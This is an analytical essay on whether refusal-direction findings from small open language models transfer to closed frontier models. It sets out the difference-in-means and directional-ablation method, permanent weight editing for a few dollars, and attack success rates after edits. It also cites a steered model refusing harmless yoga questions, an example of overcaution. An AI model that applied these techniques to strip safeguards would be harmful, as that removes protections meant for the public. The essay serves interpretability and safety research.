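# Do refusal findings from small open models apply to closed frontier models?

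## What was found in open models

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It consists of layers of simple computing units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts billions of these weights until the network's output fits the training data well. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, and a shrinking share to making models larger.

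During post-training, developers also teach a model to refuse certain requests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 research post, opens with an example in which a user asks how to make a bomb and the model answers, "Sorry, I cannot help you." A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway.

What researchers can learn about refusal depends on how much of the model they can access. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model (here called an open model) as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The tokenizer splits text into the short pieces, called tokens, that the model reads. A closed model takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns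 text. That procedure may include filters before and after the language model, or several language models, so an outsider who receives a refusal cannot be sure which component produced it.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and the leading ones are closed. According to *Open-weight models*, a running overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, the best open models have been about four months behind the closed frontier on average since January 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. But the experiments that shaped current thinking about refusal used older and mostly much smaller open models, usually with fewer than 100 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Researchers used open models because anyone can copy them and take them apart, which also makes their safeguards easier to remove.

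### Activations and features

For every token it reads, a model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to its values. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called the MLP processes each token separately. Researchers call the numbers at any point in this process activations. White-box access is the ability to read or change activations, which customers of a closed model do not have.

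A list of several thousand numbers also describes a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and an arrow in that space is called a direction. A widely held hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions, so that the distance an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers had already found directions for concepts including truth, sentiment and humour. An internal pattern that stands for a recognisable concept is called a feature. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the model's activations. Its encoder converts each activation into a long list in which nearly all entries are zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few nonzero entries. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction in the original space, and researchers can often label it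 by looking at the text that makes it nonzero.

A feature that appears whenever a model refuses may not cause the refusal. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the feature inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes too. If so, the feature mediates the behaviour.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and the question of whether refusal findings apply to closed models largely starts with their result. They first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that produce refusals. According to their 2024 post previewing the paper, they found the rough outlines of one but learned little from it. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests all produce one intermediate feature, something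 like "should refuse", which leads to refusal whatever the request was about. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model refusing, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

The 13 open chat models tested came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), 01.AI's Yi (6 and 34 billion), Google's Gemma (2 and 7 billion), and Meta's Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). The Qwen and Yi developers aligned their models by fine-tuning. The other developers used preference optimization, which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer.

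To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at each layer, at the few formatting tokens that sit between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. For each layer and token position they then computed

r = μ − ν

where μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν the mean over the harmless ones. This is the difference-in-means method. It yields one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position, and Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate whose removal did most to suppress refusal on 32 further harmful instructions. A candidate also had to meet three conditions. Adding it had to push the model towards refusing harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80%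 of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may simply encode the word "I", and blocking that word would prevent "I cannot" without touching whatever led up to it.

The removal step is directional ablation. Let r̂ be r scaled to length one. Then each activation x becomes

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The term r̂ᵀx is a number that measures the extent of x along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x that lies along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that part. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the extent is 3, the part to subtract is (1.8, 2.4), and the result is (3.2, −2.4), which has no extent along r̂. The part of x at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token position, so that no later layer could write the direction back in. The opposite operation, activation addition, is x' = x + r, which they applied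 only at the layer r came from.

The first test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers across the 13 models. The second test added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions, and they began to refuse them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

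Refusal was hard to measure, and either of the two scores used can mislead. One checked each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other came from Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the altered Llama-3 70B did not refuse, but it explained that the Earth is round. The altered Qwen 72B began one answer with a refusal and then supplied the harmful outline.

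Ablation can also be made permanent by applying the same subtraction to every weight matrix W that writes into the residual stream, W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, so that the edited model never produces the direction. The two procedures are mathematically equivalent. Arditi and colleagues estimated that editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 of computing. The edited models otherwise lost little capability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before the edit. But Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and all 13 models did somewhat worse on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes that are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

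These experiments make a strong case that a direction in each model controls refusal, but they do not settle what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" as a functional label and noted that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or have no meaning a person would recognise. The tests would give much the same results for a model that no longer detects harm as for one that still detects it but no longer refuses in response. The paper also gives a preliminary analysis of how one optimized suffix, a string found by automatic search that makes refusal less likely, suppresses the direction in Qwen 1.8B.

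### Uneven results within the 13 models

On a second benchmark, HarmBench, the effect varied widely between model families. HarmBench supplies harmful requests and a classifier that judges the answers, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which the classifier counts the attack as successful. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited Llama-2 and Qwen models on 159 of these requests, with and without each model's default system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

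| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference for Qwen. For Llama-2, it undid most of the effect of editing the weights, and in the two larger Llama-2 models the edit then did worse than an attack made through the prompt. On Llama-2 70B with the system prompt in place, a suffix built to work across several models had a 15.2% success rate, compared with 4.4% for the weight edit.

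The difference in default system prompts does not seem to explain the gap between Llama-2 and Qwen. Llama-2's default prompt spells out safety rules, while Qwen's only tells the model that it is a helpful assistant. But when Arditi and colleagues gave the Llama-2 prompt to the edited Qwen models, success rates fell only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% on the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% on the 14B. They also ran 12 different system prompts on the two edited 7B models. Success rates averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (5.9 points). They tentatively concluded that Llama-2 models respond more to system-level instructions in general, and left a systematic study to others.

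The edited Llama-2 resisted harmful requests when the system prompt was present, even though it could not write the refusal direction into its residual stream, so its resistance must have relied on some other mechanism. The direction may capture how Llama-2 refuses when it has no system prompt, since the input format that Arditi and colleagues list for that family contains none. Closed models normally run with a developer's system prompt, so the Llama-2 results are at least as relevant to them as the Qwen results.

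The second test, whether adding the direction is enough to cause refusal, also gave uneven results. When choosing a direction, Arditi and colleagues added it while the model answered harmless requests and scored how likely the model was to open with a refusal phrase, on a scale where zero means even odds. Llama-3 8B scored 7.7, but Llama-3 70B scored 0.13, only just above the threshold for inclusion. Size alone does not explain the gap, because Llama-2 70B scored 5.2. Still, one of the largest models they studied passed this test by a much smaller margin.

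### More than one direction

Later researchers asked whether refusal depends on a single direction or whether that is only the simplest way to control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found "concept cones", which are sets of up to five mutually perpendicular directions such that any positive mixture of them also controls refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied the Arditi method to four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ablation raised compliance with harmful requests in all four, but refusal was harder to separate from the models' general abilities than in ordinary chat models. Many of the recent gains at the frontier come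 from reasoning models.

The fullest challenge comes from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026). Joad and colleagues widened the definition of refusal beyond declining harmful requests. They included cases where a model declines because a request is incomplete, has no answer, requires a body or some ability the model lacks, or sounds dangerous but is harmless. They assembled 11 categories of refusal from four public datasets and computed a difference-in-means direction for each in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Two of these three models were also among Arditi's 13, so the choice of models explains little of the difference in results.

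The 11 directions were far from identical. Joad and colleagues compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to zero. Directions computed from different samples of the same category scored above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

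But when Joad and colleagues added these directions to the activations, the effects were very similar. They used 200 prompts chosen so that each unaltered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised refusal rates to 92–100% on the harmful prompts and 93–100% on the benign ones. Some of this similarity comes from the strong steering, since rates near 100% leave no room for differences. However, Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals with weaker steering. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rate on harmful prompts unchanged at 50%.

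The choice of direction did affect how the models refused. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about being an AI without a body, the one derived from incomplete requests produced expressions of confusion, and the safety directions produced replies about law and morality. This pattern was clearest in Gemma and less consistent in Llama.

The directions differed much more under ablation than under addition. On a common pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refuse, removing a single category's direction turned between 0% and 14% of Gemma's refusals into answers, between 14% and 39% of Llama's, and between under 1% and 74% of Qwen's. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from a mixture of all 11 categories, and removing it reversed 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. In a separate test, they report that ablating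 the direction from safety prompts sharply reduced safety refusals, while 30% to 50% of refusals remained in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the common pool, where removing the same direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, though differences in the test prompts may be the reason. Because the mixed direction is still a single direction, much of Arditi's practical claim holds, provided that one extracts the direction from a broad enough set of refusals.

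Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain how both findings could be true. For each category in Gemma and Llama, they selected latents that were active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of latents recurred across the categories, and a longer tail belonged to particular styles or subjects, such as legal disclaimers. Steering with an average of ten of these latents reproduced the general push towards refusal, while random latents had a much weaker effect. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of overlapping latents, and adding any of them activates the shared core.

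The only detailed explanation so far of why training concentrates refusal in so few dimensions comes from a very small model. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and traced the concentration to repetitive openings in the refusals used for training. Fine-tuning on refusals that began in varied ways spread the activation changes over more dimensions and made ablation less effective. This fits Arditi's appendix, where each of the five model families usually begins a refusal with one or two stock phrases. If Labunets is right, the single direction owes a good deal to the repetitive way developers wrote their refusal data, and more varied refusals could make a model harder to alter by ablation.

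### The authors' own limits

Arditi and colleagues wrote that their findings "may not generalize to untested models", particularly larger models, the leading proprietary models of the time, and future models. They called the paper an existence proof for a refusal direction and said their method of extracting it was probably not the best. According to the earlier post, the findings may not generalize because open chat models will keep growing and developers may fine-tune them by other methods.

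Joad and colleagues set a lower size limit on their claims. They make no claim about substantially larger models, such as those with 70 billion parameters, because richer or more redundant circuitry there might cause directions that behaved alike at 7 to 9 billion to behave differently. They also do not assume that the mechanism persists under substantially different alignment procedures. They do not name proprietary models, but a closed frontier model could easily fall under both exclusions. They stopped at 9 billion partly for practical reasons. The analysis needs a sparse autoencoder that fits the model, training one at scale is expensive, and they could find no public one even for the exact version of Qwen 7B that they had steered.

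## What it means for a finding to apply to another model

Saying that these findings apply to closed frontier models is a further claim, and it can mean at least five things. A reader can accept one of them and reject another without contradiction.

| Claim | What has to be true of the closed model |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour | It refuses much the same requests as the open models, in much the same way |
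| Readable harmfulness | A probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on activations, can tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Control by few directions | Removing one direction, or a handful, stops refusal, and adding one causes it |
| Same components | Corresponding attention heads and MLP units do the work of refusing |
| Cheap removal | Someone who holds the weights can strip out refusal for a small sum and keep most of the model's abilities |

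### Which claims support which

Similar behaviour is poor evidence of a similar mechanism. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, call the inference from one to the other the modeller's functional fallacy. One of their examples from animal experiments is phenol, which mammals make more soluble, and so easier to excrete, by attaching either sulphate or glucuronic acid to it. Humans use sulphate for 80% of it and glucuronic acid for 12%, rats use sulphate for 45% and glucuronic acid for 40%, and pigs use glucuronic acid for 95%. All three species clear phenol, but a drug that blocked the sulphate reaction would presumably affect humans much more than pigs. Someone who knew only that both species clear phenol could not predict this difference. Ablation also blocks one mechanism, so its effect depends on how much a model relies on that mechanism.

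If two models both refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, each model's activations must differ between the two kinds of request, at least in the last layer, because the model computes its reply from them. But a probe on the last layer may detect only an upcoming "I cannot" and nothing about harm. A closed product may also refuse because a separate filter caught the request, and then the language model's own activations may show nothing useful. Nor does a model that can distinguish harmful requests necessarily refuse them. After pre-training alone, a model could probably separate questions about explosives from questions about baking, since the texts around them differ, and still answer both.

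If a single direction controls refusal, researchers can usually read a request's harmfulness along it, because they find the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. But knowing that a few directions control refusal helps little in predicting a model's behaviour. Two models might each refuse through a single direction and still refuse quite different requests, because their developers chose different limits.

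"Same components" is harder to define. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fourth head in one model has no reason to match the fourth head in another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models could correspond. They could do the same job, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in a similar way, or occupy a particular region of the space of weights or activations. Trott treats doing the same job as the minimum, and the other four as strengthening the case that the parts correspond.

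Trott then tested two of the five, timing and depth, on a very simple kind of attention head that looks back at the immediately preceding token. The test used Pythia, a family of open models built for research, in four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed only in their random starting weights. In all four sizes, the heads emerged at about the same time, after roughly two billion tokens of training text. Their depth varied a good deal, sometimes even between runs of the same size, although all the models had the same design and training data. Trott recorded where the heads attended but did not test what they contributed to the model's predictions, so the study is far from showing a shared mechanism.

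Refusal is less likely than these heads to be a shared component. Trott suggests looking for shared components among those closely tied to predicting the next token, which every language model has to learn. Models learn to refuse in post-training, where each developer chooses its own examples, and if Labunets is right, the wording of those examples affects how many dimensions refusal occupies. A few directions can still control refusal in models whose components differ, since many different sets of heads can write along one direction. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction without mapping the circuit behind it.

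Even when two systems share a component, acting on it can have different effects. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells by binding to a receptor. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in humans and in the monkeys used to test the drug. Six volunteers received 1/500 of the dose that had been harmless in monkeys and suffered a runaway immune reaction. The suggested explanation is that, in monkeys, the type of cell that drove the reaction lacks the receptor. Similarly, a closed model could have a refusal direction much like those in open models, but also have other mechanisms that react when someone changes that direction.

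The claim that refusal can be removed cheaply comes closest to following from the claim that a few directions control it. Someone who has the weights and knows the direction can edit it out for a few dollars of computing. But the direction may control refusal only in some conditions, as in Llama-2, where the system prompt restored most refusals. Refusal may also be entangled with other abilities, as it was in the reasoning models, and removing it then damages the model.

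Refusal may be easy to remove even if no single direction controls it, because an attacker could retrain the weights on examples of compliance. For a closed model, this would apply only if someone stole the weights or the developer released them, since customers cannot edit the weights.

### Two models with identical transcripts

Suppose two closed models have given identical responses to every prompt anyone has sent them, but refuse by different internal mechanisms. Model S (for single) scores how harmful a request is and writes the score along one direction, and its later layers trigger a refusal if the score exceeds 1. Model R (for redundant) has three groups of heads that score the request's harmfulness from different features, such as its vocabulary, apparent purpose and likely consequences. Each group writes its score along its own direction, at right angles to the other two, and R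 refuses if any of the three scores exceeds 1. The numbers in this example are invented.

The existing transcripts are not enough to tell S from R. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) makes the general point about causal inference that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution, so getting the distribution right does not identify the mechanism. A new and unusual prompt might separate the two models. If it suppressed S's only score, S would answer, while R would still refuse unless the prompt suppressed all of its scores at once. But if the two models agreed on every possible prompt, no experiment available to a customer could distinguish them.

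They would still differ in how they respond to changes in their activations. Suppose a harmful request produces a score of 5 in S and scores of (6, 3, 0) in R. Ablating S's direction reduces the 5 to 0, and S answers. Ablating R's first direction changes the scores to (0, 3, 0), and R still refuses because 3 exceeds 1. Researchers would have to ablate the second direction as well to make R answer.

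The opposite test, adding a direction while the model handles a harmless request, does not distinguish S from R. Adding 2 along S's direction makes S refuse, and adding 2 along any one of R's directions makes R refuse. So even when adding a direction causes refusal, the model may have other ways of refusing. Joad and colleagues' results look somewhat like this, since their 11 directions differed far more under ablation than under addition.

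The difference-in-means method can hide the fact that R has three separate routes to refusal. Suppose that R's three scores are equal on average over many harmful requests. The method yields a single direction that weights the three scores equally, and ablating it subtracts their mean from each. For the request above the mean is 3, so (6, 3, 0) becomes (3, 0, −3) and R still refuses. But if every harmful request raised the three scores equally, (3, 3, 3) would become (0, 0, 0) and R would answer, passing the ablation test that Arditi and colleagues used. Their result therefore shows that, for the requests they tried, one direction captured enough of the refusal signal to switch refusal off, but not whether one process or several produced the signal, or whether other kinds of request would raise the scores by different amounts.

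A backup route that stays inactive until the main one fails would be even harder to find. Pharmacologists saw something similar with compactin, the first statin, which blocks an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes how compactin had almost no effect on blood cholesterol in rats, because the rat liver responded by making more of the enzyme. The drug did work in dogs and monkeys. A language model with such a backup would look like S in every transcript and in every recording of its activations during normal use. Only an intervention would reveal the backup, such as ablating directions singly and then together.

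For some purposes the difference between S and R hardly matters. An attacker who has R's weights and has found all three directions can remove them with about as much compute as removing one, so the finding that removal takes little compute could hold for both models. Finding the directions would take more effort in R.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists face a similar difficulty when they test a substance on rats to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation. Extrapolation means applying a causal finding from a population that researchers have studied to a target population that they cannot study in the same way. Trott, who reviewed the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, thinks that many of the difficulties in language model research are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

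The simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out that the less anyone knows about the two populations, the fewer reasons for doubt they will have, and the better justified the extrapolation will seem. Findings can fail to carry over even between closely related species. LaFollette and Shanks cite a comparison in which rats and mice gave the same result for only 70% of the substances that researchers tested for causing cancer.

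A better justification would be that the same mechanism operates in both populations, but researchers then have to establish that. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the difficulty with a study population in which X causes Z and Z causes Y. To show that the target works the same way, researchers would have to learn that X causes Z and Z causes Y there too. They would then already know that X causes Y in the target, which makes the original study redundant. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. For refusal, X is a harmful request, Z is a high value along a refusal direction, and Y is the refusal. Anyone able to check both links inside a closed model could run Arditi's experiment on it directly and would not need Llama or Qwen.

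Steel replies that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it covers the right part. In the method he calls comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the organism they can study. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. The most useful stage to compare is a bottleneck, a point late in the mechanism through which every influence on the outcome has to pass, because earlier differences matter only if they change what happens there.

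Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that causes liver cancer in rats but has much weaker effects in mice. People with high exposure had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes it too, and a trial in people would have been unethical. Biologists found that the first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second stage mice detoxify the product very effectively, and rats and humans do not. In rats, the product bound to DNA and led to a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that rats were a better guide than mice to aflatoxin's effects in humans.

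In Russo's summary of Steel's theorem, researchers may infer that X promotes Y in the target if the mechanism works in at least some of its members and the different paths from X to Y do not counteract one another. The theorem does not give the size of the effect. For refusal, it could at most support the claim that removing the refusal direction weakens refusal in a closed model to some extent. Among the open models, that claim holds both for Llama-2 70B with its system prompt, where the effect is slight, and for Qwen, where it is large.

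Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that Steel escapes the circle. They argue that researchers in the aflatoxin case established every similarity and difference by studying human material, which made the rats redundant. This seems too strong, because the human cells showed DNA damage in a dish, and the rats linked that damage to tumours in a living animal. Researchers still had to assume that the same link holds in people, so Steel's method makes the circular assumption smaller but doesn't remove it.

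Their other objection is harder to answer. Researchers may misidentify the bottleneck, or the intervention may trigger another mechanism that bypasses it. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden death after a heart attack. In a trial of 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo.

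Everything that affects a language model's next token passes through the residual stream at the end of the last layer. But the residual stream has thousands of dimensions, and comparing an open and a closed model at that point might show only that both were about to write "I cannot". Comparing the middle layers would be more informative, but researchers cannot assume that refusal passes through a bottleneck there, since the edited Llama-2 could refuse without the refusal direction.

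Khosrowi also distinguishes explaining something that has already happened in the target from predicting the effect of something that has never happened there, which is harder. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Khosrowi's example of the harder problem is a plan to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets in a region that has never had them. Statistics from the region cannot show whether people will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Outsiders predicting the effects of ablation on a closed model have the same problem, since they can collect any number of refusals but cannot observe the model with a direction removed.

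Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately and asking people with local knowledge. For example, researchers could check whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes from the region without handing out any nets. The developer of a closed model could supply both kinds of evidence. It could measure one part of the model's internals, which would be like testing the mosquitoes, and describe how it wrote its refusal training data, which would be like local knowledge. If Labunets's result on a very small model holds more widely, that description would be informative even to someone who can't see the model's activations.

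### How far indirect evidence should move a judgement

Without white-box access, outsiders have to rely on observations that are more likely if the mechanism is shared than if it is not. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying by this ratio updates the odds on the claim:

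odds after = odds before × P(observation | claim true) / P(observation | claim false)

Suppose someone starts at even odds, 1 to 1, that a closed model shares the open models' mechanism for refusal. Suppose also that an observation would turn up 60% of the time if the mechanism is shared and 30% of the time if it is not (these numbers are again invented). The ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. An observation with probabilities of 6% and 3% would have the same effect because the ratio is the same. One with probabilities of 95% and 90% would raise the probability only from 50% to 51%, because it is very likely to turn up either way. The result also depends on the starting probability, so someone who began at 20% would reach only 33% after the first observation.

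Each transcript is equally probable whether S or R produced it, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and even a million transcripts would not change the odds.

Several observations can be much stronger evidence than one, or no stronger, depending on how they are related. Suppose a second observation also has a probability of 60% if the mechanism is shared and 30% if it is not, and that knowing the first observation changes neither figure. The odds double again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second observation instead follows from the first, it is certain whether or not the mechanism is shared, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 67%. Most real cases fall in between. For example, if the first observation raised the probability of the second to 80% on a shared mechanism and 60% otherwise, the second would have a ratio of 1.33 and would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from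 67% to 73%.

Biologists value results from species that differ from one another. The earliest experimental evidence that cholesterol damages arteries came from rabbits, and more experiments on rabbits alone could not have ruled out a peculiarity of rabbits. According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, the case for an effect in humans grew as researchers reproduced the result in many other species, although rats and dogs were not as susceptible. Experiments on refusal directions should be judged the same way. Where Joad and colleagues found refusal directions in models that Arditi's group had already studied, their results make the original measurement more trustworthy but hardly change the odds that a closed model has such directions.

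## Whether the models studied are a fair sample

All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested had a direction whose removal reduced refusals. Applying this result to a closed model means treating the 13 as a sample from a group that includes the closed model.

Suppose that a share p of all such models are exceptions, meaning that removing one direction does not stop them refusing. The probability of drawing 13 independent models and meeting no exception is (1 − p)¹³, which falls to 5% when p is about 21%. So 13 successes out of 13 rule out, at the usual 95% level, a share of exceptions above 21%. For n independent models the formula is

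upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 13 models are not independent, however. Meta made Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B at the same time and by much the same process, so testing all three is closer to testing one model three times. If only the five families count as independent, the bound rises to 45%. If only the four developers count, it rises to 53%, so half of all models could be exceptions.

*Refusal Structure Across Models*, an individual's informal web page, reports exceptions among seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Removing a single direction produced compliance with at most 80% to 96% of harmful requests in four of them, 39% in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, 21% in Llama-3.2 1B and 15% in Llama-3.2 3B. Two of the four successes, Qwen 1.8B and Gemma 2B, were already among Arditi's 13, so only two of the five new models were clear successes. Pooling the new models with the 13 gives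 three exceptions in 18, counting Phi, and an upper bound of about 38% on the share of exceptions, even if all 18 are independent. The pooled figure is rough because the two sources used different tests of success. Both clear failures are Meta models, but all five Meta models in Arditi's sample passed, so a model's developer is a weak guide to whether one direction controls its refusals.

These bounds apply to a closed frontier model only if it comes from the same population as the 13 models in the sample. Studying more models from that population would not remove this limit, just as interviewing more people in one town would not show what people in another country think. Closed frontier models are mostly larger than the 13, and many of them reason before they answer. Their developers may have trained them to withstand attacks, and usually run filters around them. Any of these differences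 could matter, and open models provide some evidence on all of them except the filters.

### Size

Arditi's sample is far from the frontier mainly because its models are small and old, rather than because they are open. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the frontier by four months, or 8 points on its capability index, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but even an eight-month lag is short compared with the age of the models in the refusal studies. Anyone with enough hardware can test larger and newer open models.

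Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, studied refusal directions in 24 open models, from 0.6 billion parameters up to Moonshot's Kimi K2 with about one trillion. They work for a security company that wants models to help with authorised hacking, so they computed the directions from cybersecurity requests. They used a separate direction for each layer, edited at most 30% of the layers, and sorted the models into three tiers by each model's largest drop in refusals.

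Their conclusion was that susceptibility does not depend on size. Kimi K2 lost 22.8 percentage points of refusal, while Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, lost none. Qwen3 8B lost 38.9 points and Qwen3 14B only 1.4. But grouping their models by size gives a less clear answer:

| Parameters | Models | High susceptibility | Partial | Resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 billion | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
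| 10 to 100 billion | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The larger models resisted this edit more often, but size may not be the reason. Six of the seven largest are mixture-of-experts models, compared with one of the eight smallest. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many small networks, called experts, instead of one MLP. Hadetskyi and colleagues considered the method of safety training the best predictor, and reported that models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lost only 5 to 8 points. But every GRPO model on their list is a Qwen3, and Qwen3 8B was among the most susceptible models, so the evidence for this predictor is weak.

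"Resistant" also has a narrow meaning here. According to Hadetskyi and colleagues, other tools remove refusal from Mistral-Large, but across all subjects at once. They add that public "uncensored" versions of Kimi K2 refuse only 0% to 20% of requests in any subject. These versions are the best evidence that refusal is also easy to remove from very large models. Their own experiments on all 24 models took about 600 GPU-hours, and no model's MMLU score fell by more than 0.028 on a 0-to-1 scale.

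The case for a single refusal direction is weaker at this size. After the cybersecurity edit, Kimi K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on Hadetskyi's own prompts, but the model still refused every request for explicit content and 44% to 88% of requests in the other subjects. If one direction carried all of its refusals, removing that direction should have affected every subject. The contrast was smaller on 360 prompts from public benchmarks, where cybercrime refusals fell from 88% to 51% and misinformation refusals from 98% to 74%. The uneven drop fits Joad and colleagues' finding that different categories of refusal have different directions in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it may not be an effect of scale.

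Hadetskyi and colleagues also suggest that refusal is spread over more layers in very large models. Editing layers spread through the model removed up to 70 points more refusal than editing the layers with the strongest signal. But they saw such gains in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B as well as Kimi K2. They also placed Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, the two clear failures on the informal web page, in their most susceptible tier. The web page's failures and this ranking could both be right if each layer of these small models has its own refusal direction, as the web page proposes. No single direction would then control refusal, but removing a different one at each layer would still work.

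Two weaknesses affect all of these figures. Hadetskyi and colleagues counted refusals by matching 31 stock phrases, and they didn't test edits to more than 30% of the layers. They also didn't test the largest open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July with 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Reasoning before answering

Many frontier models now write out their reasoning before answering, but none of the 13 models in Arditi et al. did. The written reasoning becomes part of the model's input when it replies, so a refusal can depend on that text as well as on the activations that a researcher alters.

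In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of activations and written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. Steering the activations reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place, 70% when it was deleted, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. The new reasoning kept 48% of this last effect after the steering stopped. Reasoning therefore made refusal more robust to steering applied only at the end, but gave little protection against steering throughout. These results come from one small model that learned to reason by imitation, though *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also found that ablation raised compliance in the four models it studied.

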